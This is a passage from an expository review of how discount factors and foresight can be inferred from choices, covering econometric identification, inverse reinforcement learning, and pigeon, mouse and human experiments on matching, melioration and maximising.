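An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some feature of the situation affects future payoffs but not the value of the present payoff. If choices change when that feature changes, the cause must be concern for the future. Abbring and Daljord collect examples from field studies. In one, American patients with drug insurance paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost over the next range of spending. A short-sighted patient would cut back only after passing $2,510, whereas a far-sighted patient who was close to that threshold late in the year would cut back before reaching it, even though she still paid only 25 per cent of the cost of today's prescription.

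Suppose the experimenter is sure that Dora finds the two buttons equally attractive just after a Right press. The immediate advantage in the last column is then zero, so 0.41 = 0.69γ and her discount factor is about 0.58. This estimate still depends on the assumption about the reference option. If Right is worth 0.5 more to her after a Left press than after a Right press, the better state is worth 1.19 more instead of 0.69, and the discount factor falls to 0.34.

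The same data refute a different restriction, that Left is worth as much to her after a Left as after a Right. If that were true, she would press Left equally often in both states, because a Left press leads to the same future from either. Her rates of 80 and 60 per cent show that she doesn't. Abbring and Daljord note more generally that with two states and two options, equal payoffs across the states rule out choices that depend on the state. So choices can sometimes refute an exclusion restriction, but a false one may also fit them perfectly and yield the wrong discount factor. The experimenter can then defend or reject it only on other grounds.

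### Why several discount factors can fit

Many applied economists assumed that one valid exclusion restriction is enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that it usually isn't. When the present payoff is equal in two states, their condition says in effect that

difference in log odds = γ × difference in what is at stake later.

The difficulty is that what is at stake later also depends on γ. It combines the choice's effect on the next period, which does not depend on γ, with its effects on the periods after that, which count for more as γ rises. If those more distant effects are in the opposite direction to the effect on the next period, a patient player has less at stake overall than an impatient one.

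In one of their examples, with three states, the difference in log odds is 0.04, and both 0.34 and 0.95 solve the equation. The difference in stakes is about 0.118 at 0.34 and about 0.042 at 0.95, and multiplying each value by its difference in stakes gives 0.04 both times. An experimenter with this data and a valid restriction could not tell whether the player was very patient or rather impatient.

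They prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only finitely many discount factors can fit, provided that the choices differ between the two states or the next-period effect is not zero. The maximum number depends on how long a choice affects later prospects. If two different choices lead to the same prospects once the player has followed each with the reference option ρ times, at most ρ discount factors fit. The state of Dora's machine depends only on her last press, so her discount factor is unique. If it depended on her last ten presses, at most ten discount factors would fit.

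A second restriction helps in principle. In another of their examples, discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 satisfy one restriction, 0.07 and 0.90 satisfy another, and only 0.90 satisfies both. But when they add sampling noise so slight that the choice probabilities are unchanged to two decimal places, the estimated set becomes 0.10 to 0.28 together with 0.79 to 0.91. In this case the choices are good evidence against moderate patience, but not good evidence of whether concern for the future is strong or weak.

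A player who doesn't respond at all when her future prospects change may have a discount factor of 0. Abbring and Daljord show when this conclusion is justified. If the change affects the next period, even a slightly positive discount factor would produce some response, so 0 is the only value near 0 that fits. They call this local identification of myopic preferences. But a much larger discount factor may also fit if the effects on more distant periods exactly cancel the effect on the next. A lack of response therefore establishes myopia only if the discounted sum of the effects is nonzero at every positive discount factor. An experimenter can ensure this with a change that improves some later payoffs and worsens none.

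### Using the approach of the end

Economists have recently studied a different source of information, the way choices change over time. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, assume that rewards stay constant over time but allow them to take any value. In their example, a firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine that is either in good condition or worn. If the firm becomes more or less likely to repair a machine in the same condition from one date to the next, the immediate reward cannot explain the change.

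With two dates, any discount factor fits, because the experimenter sees only the product of the discount factor and an unknown change in the value of the future. A third date provides a second comparison, and the two changes in value are linked because the firm's valuation at one date includes its valuation at the next. In one example, the firm repairs a good machine with probability 0.2515, 0.2719 and 0.3363 at the three dates, and a worn one with probability 0.5767, 0.6023 and 0.6726. For the good machine, the equation reduces to −0.1057 = γ × (−0.1321), which gives a discount factor γ of 0.80, and the worn machine gives the same value.

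The method works only if choice probabilities change over time. If they are the same at every date, every discount factor fits, as happens with a player in the Harvard game who sees no end to it. Announcing the end can therefore separate Ben, who should switch to the tempting option for the last few trials, from a version of Ana who likes the far-sighted button. The experimenter needs to know only that her liking for the button stays the same, not how strong it is.

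Estimates of the discount factor can be very imprecise. Liu and Lin simulated choices over seven dates with a true discount factor of 0.80. In their least informative design, the typical 95 per cent confidence set with 10,000 simulated choosers covered the whole range they searched. With a million choosers, it was still 0.74 wide. In more informative designs, a million choosers gave a typical error of about 0.06. A laboratory could not recruit nearly this many people, but an experimenter can also choose a task in which the future matters more.

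People with present bias, who put extra weight on the present, are harder still to study. A common model multiplies all later rewards by one factor in addition to the usual discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* extends the negative result to such people. With two exclusion restrictions, only finitely many combinations of the two factors fit the choices, but in practice the choices mainly determine the product of the two factors. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that choices over time can determine both factors when the horizon is finite and rewards are constant. When Liu and Lin adapted Tsubota's method to simulated choosers with present bias, estimating the extra factor reduced the systematic error in the discount factor but increased the total error, even with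 a million choosers.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests a different kind of evidence, namely whether people restrict their own future options. This seems promising for tests of foresight too. Someone who locks away her savings gets nothing for it at that moment, so an unusual liking for an immediate payoff is a less natural explanation for her choice.

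### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. They usually take the discount factor as given, but even then behaviour doesn't fully determine the rewards. Suppose a player receives a bonus on entering a state and loses the same amount on leaving it, with an adjustment for discounting. The bonuses and losses cancel along any path, except for a starting amount that no choice affects, so the player's behaviour doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states generally that, for a given discount factor and known effects of choices, behaviour determines rewards only up to changes of this kind, however rich the data.

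Such changes matter when somebody uses the inferred rewards to predict behaviour in a new situation. Rawat and Rust note that two reward functions can produce the same behaviour under one rule for how choices affect the state but different behaviour under another. In the Harvard game, for example, if the experimenter removes the later effect of a far-sighted choice and tells the players, Ben switches to the tempting button, while the version of Ana who likes the far-sighted button keeps pressing it.

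Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who do not discount by a constant factor. Their example is someone who values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its full worth. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. Before buying, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1 and would rather go home. She may stick to the plan anyway, buy the membership and never use it, or foresee her change of mind and not buy it. To infer her rewards from her choices, an observer must therefore know both how she discounts and how she deals with such reversals.

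The main result covers any discount function, including one that counts a fixed number of steps in full and ignores the rest. Suppose an observer knows exactly how a person discounts and has unlimited data on her noisy choices. In almost any task that ends after a bounded number of steps, the observer still cannot infer how she would choose if she weighted the next step differently relative to the present one. A reward function other than her true one also fits all the data but predicts different choices under the new weighting.

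In the Harvard game, for example, Ana responds only to the difference between the two options' chances of paying. Her choices therefore carry no information about the part those chances have in common, which rises with the number of recent far-sighted choices. If the experimenter removed that part, she would play as before, but the best long-run strategy would change from never taking the tempting option to always taking it. So even an observer who knew that Ana was short-sighted could not work out from her choices what would be best for her in the long run.

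### Modelling people as short-sighted

Foresight and rewards are hard to infer together, so one approach is to assume a degree of foresight and infer the rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much a wrong assumption affects the results. They simulated people with various biases, including two kinds of myopia (a low discount factor and a limited number of planning steps). A program inferred each simulated person's rewards from their behaviour. When the program modelled a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, its estimates could be worse than its initial ones, which used no behavioural data.

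When the program modelled the bias correctly, short-sighted behaviour could reveal more about rewards than rational behaviour. In a driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not he likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if he likes speed and stays in lane if he doesn't, so his behaviour reveals his preference. A program that modelled the right type of bias, but not its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

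This is encouraging if we already know that a person is short-sighted, but it doesn't help us find out whether she is. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because, with real people, they would have had no independent knowledge of the rewards and could not have checked their inferences.

Some work infers rewards and discounting together by making further assumptions. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, give conditions under which an investor's optimal decisions determine how she values consumption and wealth and how she discounts over time. They assume that the observer knows how the market behaves and that the investor always prefers more, with diminishing returns. They also report an earlier result that, when the discount factor is known, observing an agent in two suitably different environments can be enough to determine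 the rewards. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* obtains both the discount factor and the payoffs by placing restrictions on the payoffs.

### Whether paying money settles the question

An experimental psychologist may reply that this is a problem only for field data, because in a laboratory the experimenter pays money and the rewards are therefore known. The reply is strong, and Abbring and Daljord's method supports it, because the method also works when the payoffs in two situations differ by a known amount. Suppose that Dora's machine always pays 1 cent for Right, and pays 3 cents for Left after a Left and 1 cent for Left after a Right. If she cares only about money, the 2 extra cents explain why her log odds of choosing Left rise from 0.41 after a Right to 1.39 after a Left, so each cent adds 0.49. After a Right, both buttons pay the same, so her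 preference for Left must come from the later rewards she expects. This again gives a discount factor of 0.58.

But a small preference for one button can produce the same choices as planning. A player with a discount factor of 0 who values pressing Left 0.83 cents more than pressing Right would also press Left 80 per cent of the time after a Left and 60 per cent after a Right. Swapping the buttons' positions between players would cancel a shared preference for one side in the group average, but would not show which individuals plan.

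Raising the stakes is a better test. If the machine pays ten times as much, a player who merely likes Left should still press it about 60 per cent of the time after a Right, when both buttons pay the same. A planner should now press Left almost every time, because the future is worth ten times as much relative to the noise. The same reasoning limits how much a liking can explain in the Harvard game. For a next-step player to take the far-sighted option throughout an 800-trial session, the liking must be worth more than $5.33 to her in total, which is as much as she could expect to earn by always taking the tempting option. With rewards of 20 cents instead of two, it must be worth more than $53.

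Effort can bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose that, for Dora, the effort of moving her hand to the other button is equivalent to losing a quarter of a cent. Her willingness to switch from Right to Left is then stronger evidence of concern for the future than it seemed, and the discount factor that fits her choices is about 0.85. An experimenter who overlooked the effort would report 0.58. Higher stakes also reduce this error, because the effort stays the same.

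Boredom is harder to handle because it changes during a session, which undermines methods that assume constant rewards. A player who tires of the far-sighted button and tries the other one near the end looks like a planner who has noticed that few trials remain. To distinguish the two, an experimenter can run sessions of different announced lengths, because boredom should depend mainly on how many trials the player has completed, while planning should depend mainly on how many are left.

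Risk attitude matters less when every reward is the same size, as in the Harvard game with two-cent rewards. A player who values each reward separately prefers a higher chance of receiving it, whether she likes or dislikes risk, though she could still misjudge or distort the chances. Risk attitude is a serious problem when a task mixes gains and losses of different sizes. To someone who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, an even chance of winning or losing a dollar is worth minus 50 cents, not zero. Chan and colleagues model loss aversion as a change in the reward function, so an experimenter who takes the programmed amounts at face value may mistake a dislike of losses for a difference in foresight.

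When players are paid at the end of the session, as in the study by Sims and colleagues, the money gives them almost no reason to discount from trial to trial. If a player understands the schedule and her choices still imply a discount factor well below 1, she must care about something besides the money, and we can't infer from the payment how much she values it.

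## Animal experiments on concurrent schedules

Much of the evidence on short-sighted choice comes from hungry pigeons pecking at two keys for food. Psychologists call this arrangement a concurrent schedule because two payoff schedules run side by side and the animal can switch between them at will. The rewards are usually equal portions of food, so the experimenter does not have to guess how an animal compares large gains with small ones. But a pigeon can learn the schedule only from the food it gets, and the experimenter cannot be sure how much it has learned.

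### Interval and ratio schedules

On a variable-ratio schedule, each response has a fixed probability of reward, as in a bandit task. On a variable-interval schedule, a timer makes a reward available after a random time. The reward stays available until the animal next responds on that side, and only then can the timer set up another. Pecking faster on a variable-interval key brings a pigeon little extra food, but the longer the pigeon stays away from the key, the more likely it is to find a reward when it returns.

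*Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) describes the experiment that started the debate. In 1961, Herrnstein let pigeons choose between two keys, each on its own interval schedule, and varied how often each schedule made food available. Each key's share of the pecks stayed close to its share of the rewards, a pattern called the matching law. Herrnstein later counted several hundred experiments, most of them on animals, that roughly agreed with it.

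Psychologists then tried to explain matching as a by-product of maximising. Charles Shimp proposed in 1969 that animals choose whichever side is more likely to deliver a reward at that moment. This is the next-step strategy, known in the animal literature as momentary or molecular maximising. Howard Rachlin and colleagues proposed in 1976 that animals behave as if they maximised the rate of reward over the whole session, which is the long-run strategy. Herrnstein and his students preferred melioration, which relies on average payoffs.

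Prelec argued that matching and maximising differ in what the animal responds to: a maximiser responds to the extra food that one more peck on a key would bring in total, whichever key delivers it, while a matcher responds to the average amount of food each key has delivered per peck. A maximiser doesn't need to know which key each reward came from, so Prelec called animals that rely on this information superstitious. He concluded that the evidence strongly favoured matching, because animals seemed insensitive to the effect of one more peck. In *Matching versus maximizing*, Kagel, Battalio and Green replied that his argument had several flaws and presented data that maximising described better.

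### Two interval schedules

When both sides are on interval schedules, the strategies lead to almost the same choices and total reward. Suppose that before each trial, a reward is added to an empty side with probability 0.3 for the rich side, R, and 0.1 for the lean side, L. The reward stays there until the animal chooses that side. If the animal last chose a side n trials ago, choosing it now yields a reward with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ for R and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for L.

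A next-step player who has just chosen L switches to R, where the chance of a reward is 0.51. R then gives a reward with probability 0.3 on each further trial, while the chance on L grows from 0.19 to 0.271 and then 0.3439. L is then more likely to give a reward, so the player returns to it and repeats the pattern RRRL. A long-run player who knows the schedule chooses R once more before returning to L, because a reward already on L will still be there on the next trial.

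| Repeating pattern | Rewards per trial | Share of choices to R | Share of rewards from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.3500 | 50% | 73% |
| RRL | 0.3603 | 67% | 75% |
| RRRL (next-step) | 0.3635 | 75% | 76% |
| RRRRL (best) | 0.3639 | 80% | 77% |
| RRRRRL | 0.3631 | 83% | 78% |

The planner earns about one more reward than the short-sighted player in 2,300 trials. Both players also come close to matching, so an experimenter learns almost nothing about how far ahead an animal looks by finding that it matches.

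The two players differ in what they do after three choices of R, so the order of choices could in principle distinguish them, but a small error in the animal's knowledge can hide this difference. If a next-step player thinks that L fills with probability 0.08 instead of 0.1, it estimates the chance on L as only 0.28 after three choices of R and 0.34 after four. It therefore chooses R a fourth time before choosing L, which is exactly the planner's pattern.

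Animals rarely follow fixed patterns, so it is worth asking how well an animal does if it chooses at random. Suppose it takes a side with probability p on every trial, and that side fills with probability f. The side then pays, on average,

f / (f + p(1 − f))

each time the animal chooses it. Raising p slightly changes the rewards per trial from that side at a rate equal to the square of this average. When the two sides have equal averages, they therefore also have equal marginal gains, and shifting choices between them brings no improvement. For such an animal, matching is exactly the best policy, so these schedules meet the earlier condition for agreement between the two strategies.

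In the example, the best random policy takes R on 79 per cent of trials and earns 0.3505 per trial. Taking R on 65 to 90 per cent of trials earns at least 97 per cent as much. Because earnings vary so little across this range, even an animal that adjusted its behaviour to earn more would get very little feedback about which allocation is best.

*The active time model of concurrent choice* states without qualification that matching maximises reward on two interval schedules. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* (2015) more cautiously calls it optimal or near-optimal. The caution is justified because whether matching maximises reward depends on how the animal switches sides.

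Gene Heyman and Duncan Luce argued in 1979 that matching does not follow logically from maximising. They considered an animal that moves back and forth between two interval schedules in continuous time. Let T₁ and T₂ be the average times that the schedules take to set up a reward, p the share of time spent on side 1, and C the average length of a round that includes one visit to each side. If the visits end at random moments, then

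reward rate = p/T₁ + (1 − p)/(T₁ + (1 − p)C) + (1 − p)/T₂ + p/(T₂ + pC).

The first two terms are the rewards from side 1. The animal collects some as soon as the timer sets them up, because it is already there, and finds others when it returns. The last two terms are the rewards from side 2, which it collects in the same two ways.

One of their cases had average set-up times of 60 and 180 seconds. If a round takes ten seconds on average, a matching animal spends about 75 per cent of its time on the 60-second side and earns 78.8 rewards an hour. The best allocation, 90 per cent, earns 79.0, so the animal loses only about one reward every four hours by matching. If a round takes a minute, the loss rises to about one reward an hour, or 1.3 per cent.

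The best allocation is so far from matching here because the length of a round is fixed in the equation. An animal that chooses at random on each trial switches less often when it favours one side more strongly, so it leaves rewards uncollected for longer. This added delay moves its best allocation back to the matching point.

Rachlin objected that the rates an experimenter programmes are not the rates an animal obtains. The distinction is fair because the matching law concerns obtained rates, but it makes little difference here. The programmed share of rewards on the 60-second side is 75 per cent. A matching animal obtains just over 75 per cent there with ten-second rounds and 77 per cent with one-minute rounds, while the best allocation is above 90 per cent for both.

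So the allocations of real animals could in theory refute the claim that they earn as many rewards as possible. But an animal that matches may have failed to look ahead, or it may have looked for a better allocation and been unable to detect a gain of one reward every four hours.

### Mice and humans on a discrete interval task

In *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency*, López-Yépez, Martin and colleagues (2021) used a task with the same rules as the example. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a left or right port for a drop of water, and people playing a computer game chose between two apple trees. Nobody told the people how the trees worked. In the most unequal condition, the two sides filled with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. The probabilities changed after 50 to 150 trials for the mice and 20 to 30 for the people.

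They compared the choices with those of several simulated agents that they call optimal. The best informed of these, the Oracle, is given the chance of reward on each side and always chooses the side with the higher one, so it is a next-step player in the terms used here. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, it chooses the lean side on every fifth trial and earns 0.4499 rewards per trial. Choosing the lean side on every seventh trial would earn 0.4517, so the Oracle is not quite optimal. The mice completed about 610 trials in an average session, so even if the probabilities had stayed the same throughout, perfect planning would have earned them only one more drop of water than the Oracle's strategy.

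Mice and humans tended to switch sides immediately after a choice, but over a longer stretch they tended to return to the side they had chosen more often. López-Yépez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Oracle when they drew the probabilities at random from a wide range, and they suggest that the animals behave as if any probabilities were possible. Mice had a weaker tendency to switch when the two sides were more unequal, which makes sense because the side they would be leaving is then more often the better one.

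This is reasonable evidence that the animals' habits suit the task, but not that they plan, because the benchmark strategy maximizes only the chance of reward on the next trial. The animals do not quite follow that strategy either. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, a player who has just chosen the rich side twice has a 0.271 chance of reward on the lean side, compared with 0.4 on the rich side, so switching that soon is a mistake even for the next trial. Switching too soon loses little reward, though, since strict alternation earns 0.415 per trial, about 92 per cent of the maximum.

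### An interval schedule against a ratio schedule

Short-sighted players lose much more reward when a ratio schedule replaces one of the interval schedules. In Prelec's example, option A gives a reward with probability 0.03 each time the player chooses it. Option B is an interval schedule that fills with probability 0.02 on each trial, whether or not the player chooses it. The table compares three rules. Many sequences of choices satisfy matching, so the matching row shows the result for a player who chooses at random.

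| Rule | Choices | Rewards per 100 trials | Average chance of reward on A | Average chance of reward on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 12 of A, then one of B | 4.55 | 3% | 23% |
| Next-step | A and B alternately | 3.48 | 3% | 4% |
| Matching | B on about two thirds of trials | 3.00 | 3% | 3% |

The next-step player loses nearly a quarter of the possible rewards, and the matcher loses about a third. When both sides run on interval schedules, a reward can build up on either side while the player is away from it, so the effects of a choice on later rewards can cancel. Here only B improves while the player is away, so the long-run player mostly chooses A and occasionally visits B to collect what has built up.

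The choices of an animal that knew this schedule and made no mistakes would also reveal something about its discount factor. It should alternate between A and B if its factor is below about 0.37. It should choose A twice before each B with a factor of 0.5, five times with a factor of 0.9, and 12 times with no discounting. Choosing B on more than half the trials, as the random matcher does, is not optimal at any discount factor, because A is the better choice right after B. Impatience alone therefore cannot explain why an animal would choose B that often. The animal may not be tracking its last choice, or it may value something besides food.

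Herrnstein and Heyman tested pigeons on schedules of this type in 1979. The birds approximately matched, and lost about 60 rewards an hour compared with maximising, as calculated from their pecking speed and switching rate. On two interval schedules, an animal might miss the best allocation because the loss is too small to notice, but a loss of one reward a minute is much harder to explain that way.

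One possible explanation is that pecking takes effort. A pigeon that stops to preen makes no progress towards food on a ratio key, but the timer on an interval key keeps running. A bird that values rest as well as food therefore has reason to favour the interval key. Green, Rachlin and Hanson argue in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* that the value of leisure confounded the standard tests for this reason. A sensible compromise between food and rest can then look like a failure to maximise, as can a person's liking for one button.

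A later experiment by Heyman and Herrnstein, which Herrnstein describes, seems less open to this objection. Both sides delivered food after irregular amounts of time instead of after a number of pecks. One side's clock ran only while the pigeon was on that side, so that side behaved like a ratio schedule, with time taking the place of pecks. The other side's clock ran all the time. The pigeon switched sides with a single peck, so neither side should have required much more work than the other.

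In one condition, two pigeons at first spent a quarter of their time or less on the side whose clock never stopped, and earned close to the maximum amount of food. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they moved steadily towards that side, and their food intake fell almost as steadily. By the time they matched, it had fallen by more than a third. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less food than they would have by choosing at random.

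This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies against the idea that animals maximise their overall food intake. The pigeons moved away from the better allocation after experiencing it, so they can't simply have missed it. They may still not have known that their own shift was causing the decline, because it was spread over weeks. Herrnstein also cites evidence of similar behaviour in wild pied wagtails near Oxford. They find food on a pattern much like this schedule, and spend too much time on the source they need to visit only occasionally.

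### When matching is built into the schedule

Some of the evidence for matching on interval-ratio schedules may come from the schedules themselves. The thesis *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* used a computer to simulate animals with different preferences between the two sides, and their choices matched the rewards whatever the preference. The experimenter then gave three pigeons food for longer or shorter periods to push them towards preferences chosen in advance, and they also matched at every preference.

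Prelec's example shows part of the reason. If a player chooses at random and takes B one, four or nine times as often as A, B yields 1.3, 3.3 or 6.7 times as many rewards as A. Choosing A less often reduces the rewards from A in proportion but hardly changes those from B, because B's timer sets up almost the same number. The ratio of rewards therefore roughly follows the ratio of choices, and plotting one against the other for animals whose choices are noisy will show something close to matching.

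The thesis concludes that matching on these schedules cannot show that animals match instead of maximising. This is right about the ratios, but it doesn't explain the lost food. If matching holds at every preference, it also holds at preferences that would earn the pigeons more food, so an account of their behaviour still has to explain why they settle at one that earns less.

Individual visits provide a more detailed test than totals. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reproduces the summary of an experiment in which rats chose between a ratio schedule that gave a reward once every ten responses on average and various interval schedules. The overall results roughly confirmed the matching law, but some of the results for individual visits contradicted melioration. Matching in the totals is therefore weak evidence of melioration.

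Rachlin, Green and Tormey (1988), in *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?*, designed a schedule on which matching and maximizing make opposite predictions. On an ordinary interval-ratio schedule, a pigeon can earn a reward on either side and collect it there. They removed both kinds of reward, leaving only food that a pigeon earned by working on the ratio side but had to collect on the interval side.

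Simple matching predicts that pigeons will spend all their time on the interval side, because they receive food only there. Maximising predicts that they will prefer the ratio side, where they earn the food. The pigeons followed neither prediction, spending about a quarter of their time on the ratio side and obtaining about a third of the rewards that a strict maximiser would have.

A strict next-step player who knew the schedule would also stay on the interval side, because a response on the ratio side never produces food immediately. If the pigeons' visits there were not just random, the later food must have influenced them to some extent. Rachlin and colleagues suggest that the pigeons maximised but discounted delayed rewards. They add that matching could also describe the results if the alternatives were redefined, for instance by treating time spent on the ratio side and the collection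 that follows as a single option. They conclude that matching and maximising are compatible points of view and not rival theories.

If maximising can include any degree of discounting, and matching can include any redefinition of the options, no record of choices can refute either. Choices can still refute narrower claims, and on these schedules they refuted the claim that pigeons maximise their total food over a session.

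### Vaughan's experiment

In Vaughan's (1981) *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, how a pigeon divided its choices between two keys in one four-minute period determined how often each key would deliver food in the next. The experimenter could therefore change which key was locally better without changing which overall allocation brought the most food.

In a simplified version of the experiment, the two keys deliver food at the same rate when a pigeon spends either one fifth or four fifths of its time on the right key, but the rate is high at one fifth and low at four fifths. Between these two allocations, the left key delivers food at a slightly higher rate in the first condition, and the right key does in the second. A pigeon that moves towards the key with the higher rate therefore ends up at the high-food allocation in the first condition and the low-food allocation in the second.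 A pigeon that maximises its total food should stay at the high-food allocation in both conditions.

Melioration and maximising favour the same behaviour in the first condition, so it cannot separate the accounts. In the second, Vaughan's pigeons gave more time to the locally richer key even though this reduced their food overall. This counts against long-run maximising but does not show whether the birds meliorated or followed the next-step strategy.

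Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, tried to separate these two rules by changing the length of the periods. With four-minute periods, their pigeons behaved much like Vaughan's, as melioration would predict. With six-second periods, the results were incompatible with melioration, matching and overall maximising, but consistent with the next-step rule. In their simulations, birds that followed a next-step rule reproduced the results at both lengths.

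The shorter periods help because they make a key's average reward over several minutes a poor guide to its current reward, as on the two-button machine. The simulation shows that melioration is not needed to explain Vaughan's results, but it does not prove that the pigeons in the four-minute condition followed the next-step rule.

In a 2018 replication, Vikki Bland and colleagues showed that the effect could be reversed repeatedly and reported how choices changed within a session, neither of which Vaughan had done. Most of their pigeons followed the local payoffs each time the experimenters changed them. When the birds could tell the local rates apart, they also spent more time on the richer key within sessions, even when this reduced their total food.

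The replication led to a further exchange about method. Alsop published a *Comment on Bland, Cowie, Elliffe, and Podlesnik (2018), melioration revisited* the same year, and Bland, Cowie and colleagues responded in *Dependent scheduling and evidence for melioration* (2019). In dependent scheduling, an uncollected reward on one key prevents the other key from setting up a new one. This can complicate a test of melioration, because a pigeon has to visit the poorer key from time to time to keep food coming from the richer one, so the time it spends on a key no longer depends only on that key's rate of reward.

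Even if pigeons do follow local payoffs, the reason is unclear. In the four-minute procedure, a pigeon that understood how its choices affected the rates would have to give up food now for more food minutes later. Herrnstein reports that experiments on various species find hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more slowly afterwards. An animal that discounts this way might well take the richer key despite knowing the consequences. With six-second periods, the rates next change within seconds, and the pigeons still did not maximise, so long delays cannot be the whole explanation. The pigeons may never have learned that their choices changed the rates.

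## Human experiments in which past choices change present payoffs

People are easier to test for foresight than pigeons because an experimenter can explain the schedule to them beforehand and ask them afterwards what they were trying to do. Herrnstein and colleagues did both in five experiments that followed up a 1986 experiment with 17 people. In the 1986 experiment, every press of either key earned two cents, and the choice of key affected only how long the player had to wait before pressing again. One key always gave a wait two seconds shorter than the other, but each press of it lengthened the next ten waits, whichever key the player then chose. Players had 100 practice presses and ten minutes to earn money. Always pressing the quicker key would earn only 67 per cent as much as never pressing it. None of the players found the best policy, 16 pressed the quicker key more often than the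 other, and more than 40 per cent pressed it at least nine times in ten.

### Waiting time and coin value

This could mean that people ignore later effects in general, or only when the reward is a shorter wait. Herrnstein and colleagues compared two versions of a "money machine" that dropped coins on a computer screen. For 24 people, every coin was worth one cent, and the choice of key changed how long the coin took to fall. The tempting key saved two seconds now but added 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten drops, four seconds in total. For another 20 people, the choice changed the value of the coins. The tempting key paid 0.3 cents more now but took 0.06 cents off each of the next ten coins, 0.6 cents in total.

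In both versions the later cost is twice the immediate gain, as in the Harvard game, so a player who discounts later trials by a constant factor should prefer the same kind of key in both. But in the second half of the paid session, the first group chose the far-sighted key about 22 per cent of the time and the second group about 69 per cent.

The difference could come from what players knew, because the machine displayed a coin's value as a number, but players had to estimate the seconds themselves. It could also come from their preferences. Waiting is unpleasant at the time, whereas players received the money only after the session, so impatience could affect choices more in the waiting version.

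The fourth experiment, with 64 people, tested for impatience by adding losses. Each falling coin added a cent to the player's earnings in one part of the session and took a cent away in the other. To lose as little as possible, a player had to make the coins fall slowly over the whole session. That meant always pressing the key with the quicker drop, because it slowed later drops. Someone who disliked waiting would have pressed the same key.

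When payoffs depended on the last ten choices, players pressed the quicker key on about 85 per cent of choices while they were gaining coins, but on only about 26 per cent while they were losing them. A simple dislike of waiting can't explain this. The players seem to have tried to hasten the next gain and delay the next loss, with little regard for the coins after it. Far-sighted choices were somewhat more common with losses than with gains (26 per cent against 15). Herrnstein and colleagues take this as a sign of a small motivational effect, although the difference just missed statistical significance.

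### Longer histories

On some schedules people responded to later effects. The first experiment, also with 64 people, had 150 practice choices and 400 paid ones. It loosely modelled overwork, with one key standing for work and the other for time at home. Both keys paid less the more the player had worked lately. The two keys paid the same when the player chose home 20 per cent of the time, and earnings were highest at 86 per cent. By the published formulas, a player would earn about 0.38 cents per choice at 20 per cent and 0.98 cents at 86 per cent.

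On average, people chose the home key on 70 to 80 per cent of trials when payoffs depended on the last six choices, and on 60 to 70 per cent when payoffs depended on the last 20. Most people mostly pressed the home key even though, near the best allocation, it pays about 0.75 cents and the work key about 2.4. Neither the next-step strategy nor melioration can account for this. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that the effect of choices on later payoffs was fairly easy to notice because the payoffs for both keys rose and fell together.

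In the second experiment, 16 people played a schedule on which each key paid less the more they used it. The two keys paid equally when a player chose one of them 75 per cent of the time, but total earnings were highest when the player chose that key about 33 per cent of the time. Most players' averages were about halfway between these figures, which is hard to interpret because it is close to an even split. An even split earns about 92 per cent of the maximum on this schedule, so a player who chose at random would have had little reason to change.

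In every experiment that varied the length of the history, a longer history led to fewer far-sighted choices. In the fourth experiment, lengthening it from three choices to ten reduced the share of far-sighted choices from about 54 per cent to 15 per cent when players were gaining coins.

A longer history both hides the later effect and delays it, but two results favour ignorance over impatience as the reason for short-sighted choices. In the second experiment, people who started with the 20-choice history came much closer to the crossing point than people who had first practised with the six-choice one. That practice may have taught people something about the schedule, but it is unlikely to have made them more patient. In the fourth experiment, the history covered only three choices, so the whole later effect arrived within about 15 seconds. A player who understood the schedule would prefer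 the tempting key only if a reward lost at least half its value for every nine seconds of delay, yet people took that key on nearly half their choices.

### Telling people how to earn more

If people choose short-sightedly because they don't understand the payoff schedule, explaining it should help. In the fifth experiment, 36 people played the waiting-time version in three groups of 12. The first group got no hint. The second read that choosing one side repeatedly might speed up or slow down the payoffs. The third read which side would speed up the payoffs from both sides if chosen repeatedly, and which would slow them down. In the final third of the session, the groups took the far-sighted option on about 14, 27 and 60 per cent of choices, respectively.

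This is strong evidence that knowledge matters, since the hints gave people no reason to become more patient. In the group without a hint, nobody described anything like the best rule. Those who nearly always took the tempting option often said they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time, apparently unaware that this was the worst policy.

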